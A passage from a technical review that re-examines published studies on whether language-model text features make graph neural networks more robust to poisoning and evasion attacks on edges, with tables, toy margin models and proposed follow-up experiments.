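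In the attacks on single nodes, Ma and colleagues targeted every Cora test node with more than ten edges. To save time, they targeted only a random 10% of such nodes on PubMed and ogbn-products and 50% on tape-arxiv23. In the gray-box setting, the same poisoned graph can be used against every victim.

At the high budgets, these experiments give 576 comparisons between an enhancer and shallow embeddings with the same GNN, dataset and attack. The enhancer has higher accuracy under attack in 552 of them (96%) and lower RDA in 463 (80%). Ma and colleagues conclude that LLM-enhanced GNNs are more robust "in nearly all settings" under non-targeted attacks, which describes the accuracies fairly but the RDAs less so.

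Half of the 24 cases in which the enhancer is less accurate involve ModernBert on Cora. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset. ModernBert was less accurate than shallow embeddings on Cora even without an attack.

### How much of the lead existed before the attack?

The table shows the results for a GCN under Metattack with 20% of the edges changed. It compares shallow embeddings with whichever enhancer was most accurate under the attack. Accuracies are in percent and leads in percentage points.

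| Dataset | Best enhancer | Shallow, clean → attacked | Enhancer, clean → attacked | Lead, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | E5-Large | 81.02 → 74.60 | 84.41 → 80.60 | 3.39 → 6.00 |
| PubMed | TAPE | 86.21 → 74.12 | 93.12 → 84.91 | 6.91 → 10.79 |
| ogbn-products | TAPE | 65.95 → 63.78 | 85.85 → 84.26 | 19.90 → 20.48 |
| tape-arxiv23 | TAPE | 57.72 → 51.03 | 74.47 → 71.33 | 16.75 → 20.30 |

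Ma and colleagues report that language-model features improve accuracy under attack by 8%, 15%, 32% and 40%. These percentages are relative to the accuracy of shallow embeddings, and the absolute leads are between 6 and 20 points. Most of each lead existed before the attack. On ogbn-products, the attack added only 0.58 points to a lead of 19.90. Cora has the smallest lead, but 44% of it appeared only under attack.

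Picking the best of eight enhancers after seeing the results also overstates the advantage of language-model features. The average over all eight is a fairer guide to what a new enhancer might achieve. The next table gives the average lead over shallow embeddings with a GCN, in percentage points, under Metattack at 20% and Nettack at five edges per target.

| Dataset | Metattack, clean → attacked | Nettack, clean → attacked |
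|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.6 → 3.2 | 0.3 → 4.9 |
| PubMed | 3.9 → 5.3 | 1.1 → 10.1 |
| ogbn-products | 18.3 → 18.7 | 3.6 → 8.2 |
| tape-arxiv23 | 13.9 → 15.4 | 6.8 → 8.4 |

Metattack widened the enhancers' average lead by 0.4 to 1.6 points. On Cora, much of a change that small could be random variation between runs. Nettack widened the lead by 4.6 points on Cora, 9.0 on PubMed, 4.6 on ogbn-products and 1.6 on tape-arxiv23. On Cora and PubMed, the enhancers had almost no lead on the clean target nodes, so nearly all of their lead under Nettack comes from lower sensitivity to false edges.

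The best evidence that language-model features resist poisoning therefore comes from the attacks on single nodes. Nettack also does far more damage than Metattack, which makes a difference between features easier to detect. A GCN with shallow embeddings lost 27 points on Cora under Nettack and 6 under Metattack.

The increases under Nettack also fit the report by Ma and colleagues that the gap widens as edge changes per target rise from one to five. Their explanation is that a badly damaged graph disrupts the averaging over neighbours, while the node's text still gives useful evidence of its class.

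### Where shallow embeddings lose less

Some of the 113 comparisons in which shallow embeddings have an equal or lower RDA mean little. PGA accounts for 42 of them, many on PubMed, where PGA barely affected the baseline. Without PGA, the enhancers have the lower RDA in 409 of 480 comparisons, or 85%.

Other exceptions, on PubMed under Metattack, are harder to dismiss. A GCN lost 16.9% of its accuracy with LLaMA features and 14.4% with features from Linq-Embed-Mistral, a model built to produce embeddings, compared with 14.0% with shallow embeddings. With LLaMA features, the GCN started 1.7 points more accurate than with shallow embeddings but ended less accurate, at 73.1% against 74.1%. Using a 7-billion-parameter language model therefore does not guarantee lower sensitivity.

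The most consistent exceptions are on tape-arxiv23 with a GAT, where the enhancers have the lower RDA in only 17 of 48 comparisons. Under DICE, the GAT lost 10.4% of its accuracy with shallow embeddings and between 12.5% and 21.9% with the eight enhancers. TAPE was still more accurate than shallow embeddings, but the attack cut its lead from 19.0 points to 15.1.

GraphSAGE shows the same pattern on tape-arxiv23 under NAG-R. Shallow embeddings lost 1.6% of their accuracy, while the enhancers lost between 4.3% and 9.8%. TAPE's lead fell from 11.0 points to 4.5. In both cases TAPE remains more accurate, so a defender would still prefer it, but its features made the GNN more sensitive to false edges.

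TAPE and E5-Large are the most reliable enhancers, as Ma and colleagues also conclude. Each has a lower RDA than shallow embeddings in 65 of 72 comparisons (90%), while the other six enhancers do in 77% of theirs. The robustness of TAPE and E5-Large may depend on training a language model for the particular dataset, so a shopping site that uses a general embedding model unchanged may not get results as good as TAPE's.

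### The choice of GNN can matter more than the features

GraphSAGE was the most robust of the three GNNs. Under Metattack at 20%, it had the lowest RDA in 35 of 36 combinations of features and dataset. The exception was shallow embeddings on ogbn-products, where its RDA was 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for the GCN and 4.3% for the GAT.

On PubMed under Metattack, GraphSAGE with shallow TF-IDF embeddings reached 80.1%, higher than a GCN with five of the eight enhancers, including the three that produce embeddings from large models. Switching from the GCN to GraphSAGE would therefore have helped more than replacing TF-IDF with any of those five, and it requires no language model. GraphSAGE with TAPE did better still, falling only from 94.5% to 94.1%.

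The difference between GCN and GraphSAGE can be very large under SGA. On the target nodes of tape-arxiv23, a GCN with E5-Large features fell from 77.8% to 44.2%, which was the best result for any GCN there. GraphSAGE with the same features fell only from 77.5% to 72.5%, and with shallow embeddings it still reached 61.0%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE does well because it keeps a node's own features apart from those of its neighbours. In the earlier toy case, take a node with feature $+1$, three true neighbours at $+1$ and four false ones at $-1$. A plain average over the node and its neighbours gives

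$$\frac{1+3-4}{8}=0,$$

which contains no evidence of the node's class. GraphSAGE instead receives two numbers, the node's own $+1$ and a neighbourhood mean of $(3-4)/7\approx-0.14$. If training gives them equal weight, their sum is 0.86 and still points to the right class.

Another possible reason is that Nettack, Metattack and SGA use simplified GCNs as surrogates, so their attacks may be weaker against a victim with a different architecture. But DICE uses no surrogate, and GraphSAGE still had a lower RDA than the GCN in 34 of 36 combinations under DICE. A mismatch between surrogate and victim therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

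The GAT was much less predictable, and its learned neighbour weights did not reliably protect it. Under Nettack on Cora, it lost 10.4% of its accuracy with TAPE features, half as much as the GCN. But with text-embedding-3-large it lost 37.0%, more than the GCN's 31.9%, and on tape-arxiv23 it lost more than the GCN with all nine kinds of features.

A network that ignores edges would have been a useful baseline in these experiments, since structural attacks cannot affect it. With TAPE features, such a network already beats a GCN on the clean PubMed and tape-arxiv23 graphs, so the practical value of a robust GNN on those datasets depends on whether it can beat this baseline.

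### Had the language models already seen the answers?

Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products were public long before most of the language models in these experiments existed, so a model's pretraining data may include the papers and product descriptions, perhaps with their categories. If it does, the features could encode memorized categories, an advantage shallow embeddings lack, and the GNN would rely less on the edges. GPT-3.5's high accuracy on PubMed without any training on the task is one reason to take this possibility seriously.

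Ma and colleagues noticed that the baseline's RDA ranking was better on the newer tape-arxiv23 than on the other datasets, which is the pattern leakage would produce. The enhancers have the lower RDA in 87% of comparisons on the three older datasets, but in only 62% on tape-arxiv23.

To test whether leakage explained the robustness, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples came from the test data of tape-arxiv23. They then used Metattack, DICE and PGA to attack GNNs that used the resulting features. More overlap raised accuracy under attack, but the RDA stayed roughly the same, and the robustness advantage was present even with no overlap. They conclude that leakage inflates accuracy but is not the main source of the robustness.

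The experiment is good evidence that E5-Large's advantage on this dataset does not require exposure to test answers. It also shows that a flat RDA does not rule out leakage, because leakage can raise clean and attacked accuracy by about the same proportion. The leads in accuracy on the older datasets may therefore be overstated.

But fine-tuning a small encoder on labelled test examples poorly reproduces the leakage that may have happened in pretraining. A large model's pretraining data may contain a paper's abstract many times, along with pages that cite the paper or list its subject area. TAPE also prompts GPT-3.5 for likely categories, so a memorised answer could easily enter the features. An experiment with E5-Large cannot rule out such leakage in TAPE or KEA on Cora and PubMed.

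Some models may also have been trained on the papers in Tape-arxiv23. Text-embedding-3-large, Linq-Embed-Mistral and ModernBert came out in 2024, so their training data could include papers from 2023. GPT-3.5 and E5-Large could not have been pretrained on these papers, which appeared after GPT-3.5's knowledge cutoff and E5-Large's release in 2022.

These dates allow another check on leakage. TAPE and E5-Large could not have memorised the papers in tape-arxiv23, yet each has a lower RDA than shallow embeddings in 15 of 18 comparisons there. The three models from 2024 have a lower RDA in only 32 of 54 comparisons combined. If memorised answers were the main source of robustness, the newer models should have done better. This is arguably stronger evidence against the leakage explanation than the overlap experiment, although the models differ in many other ways.

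The baseline's better ranking on tape-arxiv23 may have other causes. That dataset's shallow features come from Word2Vec, whereas the other datasets use word counts or TF-IDF. Citations also add little to the accuracy of a GCN with shallow features on tape-arxiv23, so corrupting them may reduce accuracy less.

### Earlier evidence from evasion attacks

Guo, Liu and colleagues had already reported in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) that language-model features help against false edges. They studied evasion attacks on GCNs trained with few labels, using PGD on the smaller graphs and PRBCD on ogbn-arxiv and History. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy (%) when the attacker changed 25% of the edges. Sentence-BERT is a small encoder, and Angle-LLaMA is a version of LLaMA trained to produce embeddings.

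| Dataset | Bag-of-words | TF-IDF | Sentence-BERT | E5 | LLaMA | Angle-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 22.6 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| CiteSeer | 12.7 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| PubMed | 15.9 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| WikiCS | 39.5 | 39.8 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| History | 24.0 | 61.2 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 62.9 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 55.8 | 45.4 | 45.8 |

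These results generally agree with those of Ma and colleagues, again with exceptions for particular models. Sentence-BERT and E5 did worse than both kinds of shallow features on CiteSeer. On ogbn-arxiv, E5 and TAPE's explanations did worse than TF-IDF, and the explanations lost 60.3% of their accuracy. Every kind of feature lost at least 44% of its accuracy on that dataset, so even the more robust ones were badly affected.

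These experiments fill a gap in the evidence from poisoning. If the attacker chooses edges with a surrogate that uses shallow features, the attack suits the shallow-feature baseline better than a victim with language-model features, and the baseline may look fragile for that reason alone. Guo and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of each victim. On Cora, the share of edges joining papers of the same class fell from 0.81 to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the features, which indicates that the attacker chose different edges for each victim. The attack on Cora still harmed victims with language-model features less than those with either kind of shallow features, so a mismatched surrogate cannot explain the whole advantage.

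Stored predictions may have helped the models, as Lei and colleagues object. Evasion results also don't show what a GNN learns from false edges.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that the advantage of language-model features grows with the attack budget. For example, they report that on Cora only four of seven kinds of language-model features had a smaller drop in accuracy than bag-of-words at a 5% budget, while all seven did at 25%. But the count of four relies on a misprint. They give the bag-of-words drop at 5% as 3.1%, but the accuracies (78.49% before and 73.71% after) imply 6.1%, which makes the count six of seven.

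The conclusion still holds after the correction. On PubMed, relative accuracy fell only about 2 percentage points more with bag-of-words features than with LLaMA features at an attack budget of 5%, but 12 points more at 25%.

The two benchmarks rank language models differently. In the evasion tests on PubMed, LLaMA features lost 3.9% and E5 features 13.2%. In Ma and colleagues' poisoning tests with Metattack, LLaMA lost 16.9% and E5-Large 9.0%. The attack, the number of labels and the training of the encoders all differ, so it is hard to say why the order reverses. A model's good result under evasion is not enough reason to choose it as a defence against poisoning.

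Guo and colleagues also tested InstructGLM, a GraphLLM based on LLaMA. With 5% of the edges changed, it lost 2.1% of its accuracy on Cora, compared with 6.5% for a GCN. However, the attacker had chosen the edges to fool a GCN, and the GCN was still slightly more accurate after the attack (81.7% against 80.7%).

### A much stronger Metattack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the closest comparison for poisoning in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* They tested six models with language-model features on Cora and PubMed under Metattack at a 20% perturbation rate, computing the attack on bag-of-words or TF-IDF features. The six models lost 23.1% of their accuracy on average and 37.9% in the worst case, while a GCN with shallow features lost 35.5% on average.

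Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the models with language-model features as still extremely vulnerable, while Ma and colleagues emphasise their robustness. Both studies find that these features have an advantage over shallow ones, but they report very different losses. Zhang and colleagues found that the GCN with shallow features fell to 57.4% on Cora and 52.1% on PubMed, whereas Ma and colleagues report 74.6% and 74.1% for the same attack, datasets and nominal budget.

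The number of changed edges cannot explain the gap in results. Zhang and colleagues count 1,053 malicious edges on Cora, and a 20% budget in Ma and colleagues' version of the graph allows 1,086. Differences in the surrogate, the training labels and the use of validation data could all matter. Ma and colleagues take their budgets from the earlier study but do not discuss the gap.

The two studies agree much better on Nettack. Both attacked Cora nodes with more than ten edges, making five changes per target. The score of a GCN with shallow features fell from 85.9% to 55.1% in Zhang and colleagues' study, and from 85.5% to 58.2% in Ma and colleagues' study.

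Metattack may have been unusually weak in Ma and colleagues' experiments. If so, the losses of 4% to 9% for TAPE and E5-Large on Cora and PubMed understate what a capable attacker could do. The advantage over shallow features may still survive a stronger attack. The six models in the earlier study lost, on average, about two-thirds as much accuracy as the GCN with shallow features, while Ma and colleagues' eight enhancers, with a GCN on the same two datasets, lost about four-fifths as much as their baseline. But three of the six earlier models stood out for their accuracy under attack: TAPE and two that used OFA, a system that can train a single GNN across several datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that additional knowledge, including clean data from other graphs, helped these three. Simply replacing word counts with embeddings may therefore help less than the six-model average implies.

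## Why would richer features resist changes to edges?

The usual explanation is that richer features separate the classes by a wider margin, so it takes more false neighbours to push a node over the boundary. Adding noise to the earlier toy case shows how much a margin can protect a node and when that protection stops working.

### A model of the margin

Suppose there are two classes and each node has one feature. The feature averages $+m$ in one class and $-m$ in the other, and it varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. (In the earlier toy case $m$ counted false links. Here it measures how well the features separate the classes.) Take a node whose neighbourhood contains $n$ nodes of its own class, itself included, and $k$ nodes of the other class. The average of these features has mean $(n-k)m/(n+k)$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n+k}$. A classifier that splits the classes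 at zero misclassifies the node with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(n-k)\,m}{\sqrt{n+k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table gives this error rate in percent for $n=5$.

| False neighbours | $m=0.5$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 1.3 | under 0.1 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 28.5 | 12.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 36.2 | 24.0 | 7.9 |
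| 4 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 56.0 | 61.8 | 72.7 |

Three false neighbours raise the error from 13% to 36% when $m=0.5$, but from almost zero to 8% when $m=2$. This protection ends at five false neighbours because they have richer features too, and each pulls the average four times as hard with $m=2$ as with $m=0.5$. At $k=n$ the real and false neighbours cancel out for any $m$, and beyond that richer features cause more errors than weaker ones.

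The model fits the widening gap that Ma, Wang and Yan reported under targeted attacks. In the model, the difference in accuracy between $m=2$ and $m=0.5$ grows from 13 points with no false neighbours to 28 points with three, then shrinks to zero at five. Their targets had more than ten edges, so five false edges would leave most of these nodes in the range where the gap is still growing.

It also suggests why richer features sometimes have a higher relative drop in accuracy (RDA). Near the tie, every kind of feature ends at about the same accuracy, so those that start higher lose more. Ma and colleagues report results like this for a GCN on tape-arxiv23 under SGA, which attacks a target's local neighbourhood. Accuracy fell from 68.5% to 24.8% with shallow embeddings, from 73.7% to 25.3% with KEA and from 76.1% to 24.5% with LLaMA. E5-Large was an exception, with accuracy falling only to 44.2%.

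### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is retraining. Its classifier always splits at zero, whereas a poisoned GNN learns its rule from the altered graph, which is how Metattack does most of its damage. If the attacker pushes the training nodes of both classes past the tie, the network learns the reversed rule and misclassifies 87% of untouched test nodes when $m=0.5$ and practically all of them when $m=2$. A wide margin makes it harder to push the training nodes that far, but gives no protection once the attacker has succeeded.

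The model also draws the false neighbours at random from the other class, whereas a real attacker can choose them. Suppose $m=2$ and the attacker links the target to three nodes whose features are each $-5$, three standard deviations beyond their own class average. The expected sum over the neighbourhood is then $10-15=-5$, and the error rate is about 99%, compared with 8% for random neighbours. Embedding models that scale every vector to the same length limit how extreme a node's features can be, but the attacker can still choose among the available nodes.

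The noise in the model is assumed to be independent from node to node. In a citation network, linked papers share vocabulary and probably have correlated noise, so averaging removes less noise than it would if the noise were independent. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) analyses how the graph's structure and the correlation of the features together determine sensitivity to changed edges, but it covers trained models rather than poisoning. Real graph neural networks also have more classes, more features and a second layer.

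### What random-graph theory adds

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that the classifier averages. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with the same two-class features. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% otherwise, which gives each node about as many edges as in Cora. They then added a new node and calculated the best possible guess of its class from its features, its edges and the known classes of the other nodes.

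Three edges to nodes of the other class changed this best guess for 46.8% of new nodes when $m=0.5$, but for only 5.1% when $m=2$. The size of the difference follows from the log-odds, which add up the evidence for one class over the other. The node's own feature contributes $2m^2$ on average in favour of the right class, and each edge contributes about

$$\ln\frac{0.63}{0.15}\approx1.43$$

in favour of the neighbour's class. The feature is therefore worth about a third of an edge when $m=0.5$ and more than five edges when $m=2$. Better text makes each false edge a smaller part of the evidence.

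Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the best guess at a node's class has changed. At $m=0.25$, when an attack may add as many edges as the node already has, they attribute 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to over-robustness. A defender may still want this behavior, because a paper does not change its subject when unrelated papers cite it, and a classifier that ignored those citations would be right. These were evasion tests on new nodes, so they too leave out retraining.

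The model's error rate also depends on the number of true neighbours. With no false neighbours, it is $\Phi(-m\sqrt n)$, which falls as $n$ grows. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result for a random graph whose nodes have unequal numbers of links. After one averaging step, nodes of different classes are easier to separate if their link count exceeds a threshold.

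A GAT could in principle discount false neighbours by comparing features. In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) prove that some attention mechanism can distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes if the features separate the classes widely enough. If the features separate the classes poorly, no attention mechanism can. Rich features can therefore help a GAT spot false edges, but features that separate the classes widely enough to do this reliably also let a classifier label every node correctly without the edges.

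Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, compare attention with plain averaging in the same kind of random graph. They define structure noise as $(p+q)/(p-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the edge probabilities within and between classes, and feature noise as $1/m$ (for a standard deviation of 1). Attention does better when structure noise exceeds feature noise, and plain averaging does better when feature noise is larger. With the edge probabilities above, structure noise is about 1.6, so attention should help at $m=2$, where feature noise is 0.5, and hurt at $m=0.5$, where feature noise is 2. False edges between classes raise $q$ and therefore structure noise, which strengthens the case for attention.

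These results don't fit well with the GAT's uneven record in the poisoning experiments. The theorems describe what well-chosen attention weights can do, but a GAT trained on a poisoned graph may not learn such weights. They also assume that the number of links per node grows at least as fast as $(\ln n)^2$, where $n$ here is the number of nodes in the graph. For a graph of Cora's size, $(\ln n)^2$ is about 62, while the average paper in Cora has four links.

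### Do the measurements on PubMed fit?

Ma and colleagues measured how well each kind of feature separates the classes, mostly on PubMed. Four of their measures concern the classes:

- **Silhouette score.** For each node, let $a$ be the average distance to nodes of its own class and $b$ the average distance to nodes of the nearest other class. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over the nodes. It runs from $-1$ to 1, and higher is better.
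- **Davies–Bouldin index (DBI).** For each pair of classes, add their spreads (average distances from the class centre) and divide by the distance between the centres. The index averages each class's worst value, so lower is better.
- **Embedding homophily.** This is the share of a node's nearest neighbours in feature space, not in the graph, that belong to its class.
- **Embedding–label mutual information.** Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, here the features and the class.

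The table lists these measures beside the results for a GCN under Metattack with 20% of the edges changed. The silhouette scores and the label information appear to be multiplied by 100. Homophily, accuracy and RDA are percentages.

| Features | Silhouette | DBI | Homophily | Label information | Accuracy under attack | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1.4 | 8.29 | 75.7 | 1.1 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
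| LLaMA | 1.2 | 5.43 | 76.2 | 3.7 | 73.1 | 16.9 |
| KEA | 2.1 | 6.19 | 83.1 | 2.3 | 77.7 | 12.6 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 2.5 | 5.55 | 82.7 | 2.4 | 76.7 | 14.4 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 2.6 | 5.52 | 82.3 | 2.8 | 76.5 | 13.8 |
| SimTeG | 2.9 | 5.28 | 83.5 | 2.8 | 77.8 | 12.9 |
| ModernBert | 18.9 | 1.94 | 93.1 | 16.7 | 83.6 | 7.5 |
| E5-Large | 60.2 | 0.63 | 93.4 | 53.4 | 84.7 | 9.0 |
| TAPE | 64.3 | 0.57 | 91.8 | 57.1 | 84.9 | 8.8 |

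The broad pattern supports the margin explanation. Ranking the nine kinds of features by silhouette score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy under attack (rank correlation 0.93). TAPE and E5-Large separate the classes best and have the highest accuracy under attack. LLaMA features have a slightly lower silhouette score than shallow embeddings and almost the same homophily, and they do not improve the GCN. Their low silhouette score is also an exception to the claim by Ma and colleagues that language-model features consistently cluster better.

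But the silhouette score also has a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on the clean graph, so much of that agreement only shows that well-separated features are easier to classify. RDA is a better test of resistance, and its correlation with the silhouette score is 0.82. Even this correlation comes mainly from the difference between two groups. ModernBert, E5-Large and TAPE separate the classes clearly and lose 7.5% to 9.0%, while the other six separate them poorly and lose 12.6% to 16.9%. Within the first group, ModernBert has the lowest RDA despite a far lower silhouette score than TAPE.

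The DBI and the silhouette score are imperfect stand-ins for $m$ because they count all the scatter, including scatter that a trained network can ignore. Suppose nodes have 100 features with unit noise, and only one of them differs between the classes, with $m=2$. Each class has a spread of about 10 and the centres are 4 apart, so the DBI is $(10+10)/4=5$. That is close to the values for LLaMA and SimTeG, yet a classifier that used only the informative feature would be wrong 2.3% of the time.

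The figures for label information have a similar problem. Three classes allow at most $\ln3\approx1.10$, so a figure of 57.1 presumably means 0.571. Shallow embeddings would then carry only 0.011, which is almost no information about the class. Yet in the experiments of He and colleagues, a perceptron that didn't use the edges classified 86.4% of PubMed papers correctly from shallow features. The figures must come from an approximation, perhaps one that takes the features one at a time, and they probably measure how easily the class can be read from the features rather than how much information the features contain.

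### What a fall in neighbour consistency means

Two further measures concern the graph. Neighbour consistency is the average cosine similarity between the features of linked nodes:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\cos(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}}.$$

Embedding–structural mutual information measures how much information a node's features carry about its place in the graph, such as its number of links and its PageRank score (a measure of importance based on links). Ma and colleagues report that under Metattack, the features carry less information about both in all models, and they conclude that preserving structural properties is key to robustness.

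Metattack changes only the edges in $A$ and leaves the texts alone, so the vectors $x_i$ are the same before and after the attack. Neighbour consistency falls from 39.9% to 36.0% with shallow embeddings, and from 95.1% to 91.8% with TAPE, but this fall comes from the false edges, not from any damage to the features. If all the changes were additions, the false edges would join papers with an average similarity of about 0.17 in shallow features and 0.75 in TAPE features.

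High neighbour consistency need not reflect information about the graph either. ModernBert has the highest, at 99.6% before the attack and 99.5% after it. By the same arithmetic, even the false edges join papers whose ModernBert vectors have a similarity of about 0.99, so nearly all the model's vectors must point in almost the same direction.

The structural information falls with some models but not with others. It drops from 0.42 to 0.14 with Linq-Embed-Mistral, below the 0.25 for shallow embeddings, but only from 0.47 to 0.45 with text-embedding-3-large. It stays at 0.65 with ModernBert and rises from 1.55 to 1.57 with TAPE. All the models use the same poisoned graph, so these uneven changes may largely reflect estimation error.

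### Labels, knowledge or less use of the neighbours?

If a wide margin explains the resistance, fine-tuning on labels may explain the margin. The three kinds of features that separate PubMed's classes clearly all come from models trained on the task's labels. Such a model is already a text classifier, so its features partly encode the class it predicts. The 10% of PubMed's papers used for training supply nearly 2,000 labels for three classes. Cora supplies only 271 labels for seven classes, which fits ModernBert's poor results there. If so, much of the robustness comes from using the labels twice, first to train the encoder and then to train the GNN.

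SimTeG is a counterexample. It also fine-tunes E5-Large on labels, but its features separate the classes little better than those of the untuned models, and its RDA is 12.9%. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that labels are not essential, at least under evasion. When their attacker changed 25% of the edges, fine-tuning LLaMA reduced the relative loss on five of six datasets, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. On CiteSeer, it raised the loss from 4.1% to 5.1%. By comparison, replacing bag-of-words features with untuned LLaMA features reduced the loss on Cora by about 12 points.

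Another possible explanation is pretrained or other outside knowledge, to which Zhang and colleagues attribute the good results of TAPE and OFA. But clean data from other graphs cannot explain all of OFA's results. One of the two OFA models used Sentence-BERT and was trained on each dataset separately, without other graphs, yet it still stood out. A plain GCN with the same encoder did not, so something in OFA other than the encoder probably helped in this case.

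The PubMed results also give little support to knowledge as the main cause. LLaMA and Linq-Embed-Mistral have roughly twenty times as many parameters as E5-Large or ModernBert and can probably store more knowledge, but they gave the GCN less protection. KEA and TAPE both draw on GPT-3.5. KEA, which asks for technical terms rather than a category, has an RDA of 12.6% against TAPE's 8.8%. Knowledge about the text seems to help most once training has connected it to the classes. (Memorised test answers are a separate worry, and the leakage experiment found little sign that they lower the RDA.)

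The remaining possible explanation is that a GNN with good features relies less on each node's neighbours. Guo and colleagues give this explanation and report that robustness correlates strongly with feature quality, based on five kinds of features on Cora. In the table, the gain from edges is the clean accuracy of a GCN minus that of a perceptron that ignores edges, in percentage points. The last column is the relative drop in accuracy (%) with 25% of the edges changed.

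| Features | DBI | Gain from edges | Drop under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 9.34 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| TF-IDF | 8.85 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
| E5 | 5.92 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 4.47 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA | 4.88 | 10.7 | 10.4 |

The DBI correlates with the drop at 0.90, which agrees with their claim. The gain from edges, which they do not calculate, correlates with the drop at 0.98. For each additional point a GCN gained from true edges, it lost almost one more point to false ones. However, five cases on one dataset are very few.

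Guo and colleagues also measured the DBI after the GNN had processed the features. On the clean graph, LLaMA had the worst value of the five (1.83, against 1.60 for bag-of-words), although it lost the least under attack, so good separation in the GNN's final representations does not explain its robustness. This DBI also rose least under attack with LLaMA, but that is another measure of the damage, not a cause of it.

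In the model above, a larger $m$ produces both a wider margin and lower reliance on edges, so the gain from edges cannot be used to distinguish between them. A classifier that ignores edges has an error rate of $\Phi(-m)$, which is 31% for $m=0.5$ and 2.3% for $m=2$. Averaging over five true neighbours removes 18 percentage points of error in the first case but at most 2.3 in the second, because the features already separate the classes.

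A GCN sets each neighbour's weight from link counts alone, so training cannot reduce that weight, however good the features are. Results on PubMed suggest that a GCN can be vulnerable to changes in edges even when it does not benefit from using them. In experiments by He and colleagues, the edges made a GCN with shallow features less accurate than a perceptron, yet in experiments by Ma and colleagues, such a GCN still lost 14% of its accuracy under Metattack.

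GraphSAGE, by contrast, can learn to rely less on neighbours. In the model with $n=5$, ignoring the neighbours works better once at least three are false, whatever the value of $m$, but this is only attractive when the features are good. The PubMed results are consistent with this. TAPE features lowered the RDA under Metattack from 14.0% to 8.8% with a GCN, and from 6.1% to 0.4% with GraphSAGE. E5-Large and ModernBert also lost no more than 1.1% with GraphSAGE, while the five enhancers with poor separation lost between 3.1% and 6.5%. The margin can explain the improvement with the GCN, while the near-total protection with GraphSAGE probably comes from relying more on the node's own text.

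*Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness* (2021) offers some independent support. Adding a node-feature kernel (a matrix of similarities between nodes' features) made a GCN more robust to inserted and deleted edges. The features stayed the same, so the gain came from how the network used them. However, the edges were changed at random, not by an attacker.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

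All this evidence compares encoders that differ in size, training data, use of labels and vector length at once, and the detailed measurements come mostly from one dataset with three classes. Changing one property at a time would be more informative, and the experiments would be cheap:

1. Add random noise to TAPE features until a perceptron that ignores edges is no more accurate with them than with TF-IDF. If the margin is the cause, a GCN should now lose as much under attack as it does with TF-IDF.
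2. Train an ordinary text classifier on the labelled papers, with no pretrained model, and add its class probabilities to the TF-IDF features. If this gives most of TAPE's robustness, label information is enough and pretrained knowledge is not needed.
3. Use E5-Large with and without fine-tuning, and give the fine-tuned version between 20 labels per class and 10% of the nodes. This would show how much of the protection depends on labels.
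4. Keep the features fixed and set the weight on each node's own features by hand. This would measure the effect of relying less on neighbours.

The attacker should choose edges separately for each kind of feature, because edges chosen using a shallow surrogate may bias the comparison toward language-model features. Tape-arxiv23 would be the most useful dataset to add, because the enhancers' advantage in RDA was least consistent there.

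## What happens when edges and text are attacked together?

Language-model features protect a GNN from false edges because the texts of a node and its true neighbours still indicate the right class. An attacker who also edits texts weakens that evidence, so a joint attack might do more damage than we would expect from results on each attack alone.

### Adding text edits to a structural attack

Ma and colleagues tested the simplest combination, in which the attacker chooses the edge changes and the text edits independently. They poisoned the edges with Metattack, DICE or PGA at the high budget, edited the training texts with DeepWordBug, BERT-Attack or MAYA, and trained a GCN on the result.

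With E5-Large features, the GCN classified 93.06% of PubMed's test papers correctly on clean data. Its accuracy fell to 84.71% under Metattack, 88.73% under MAYA and 77.08% under both. (Elsewhere in their paper, Ma and colleagues give the clean accuracy as 87.15%. This is probably a mistake, because the model's accuracy is still about 93% under DeepWordBug and PGA, which barely affect it.) The table compares the accuracy lost under the joint attack with the sum of the losses under each attack alone, in percentage points.

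| Dataset | Features | Metattack | MAYA | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Shallow | 12.09 | 0.67 | 12.76 | 12.82 |
| | TAPE | 8.21 | 1.37 | 9.58 | 11.88 |
| | E5-Large | 8.35 | 4.33 | 12.68 | 15.98 |
| Cora | Shallow | 6.42 | 0.48 | 6.90 | 6.67 |
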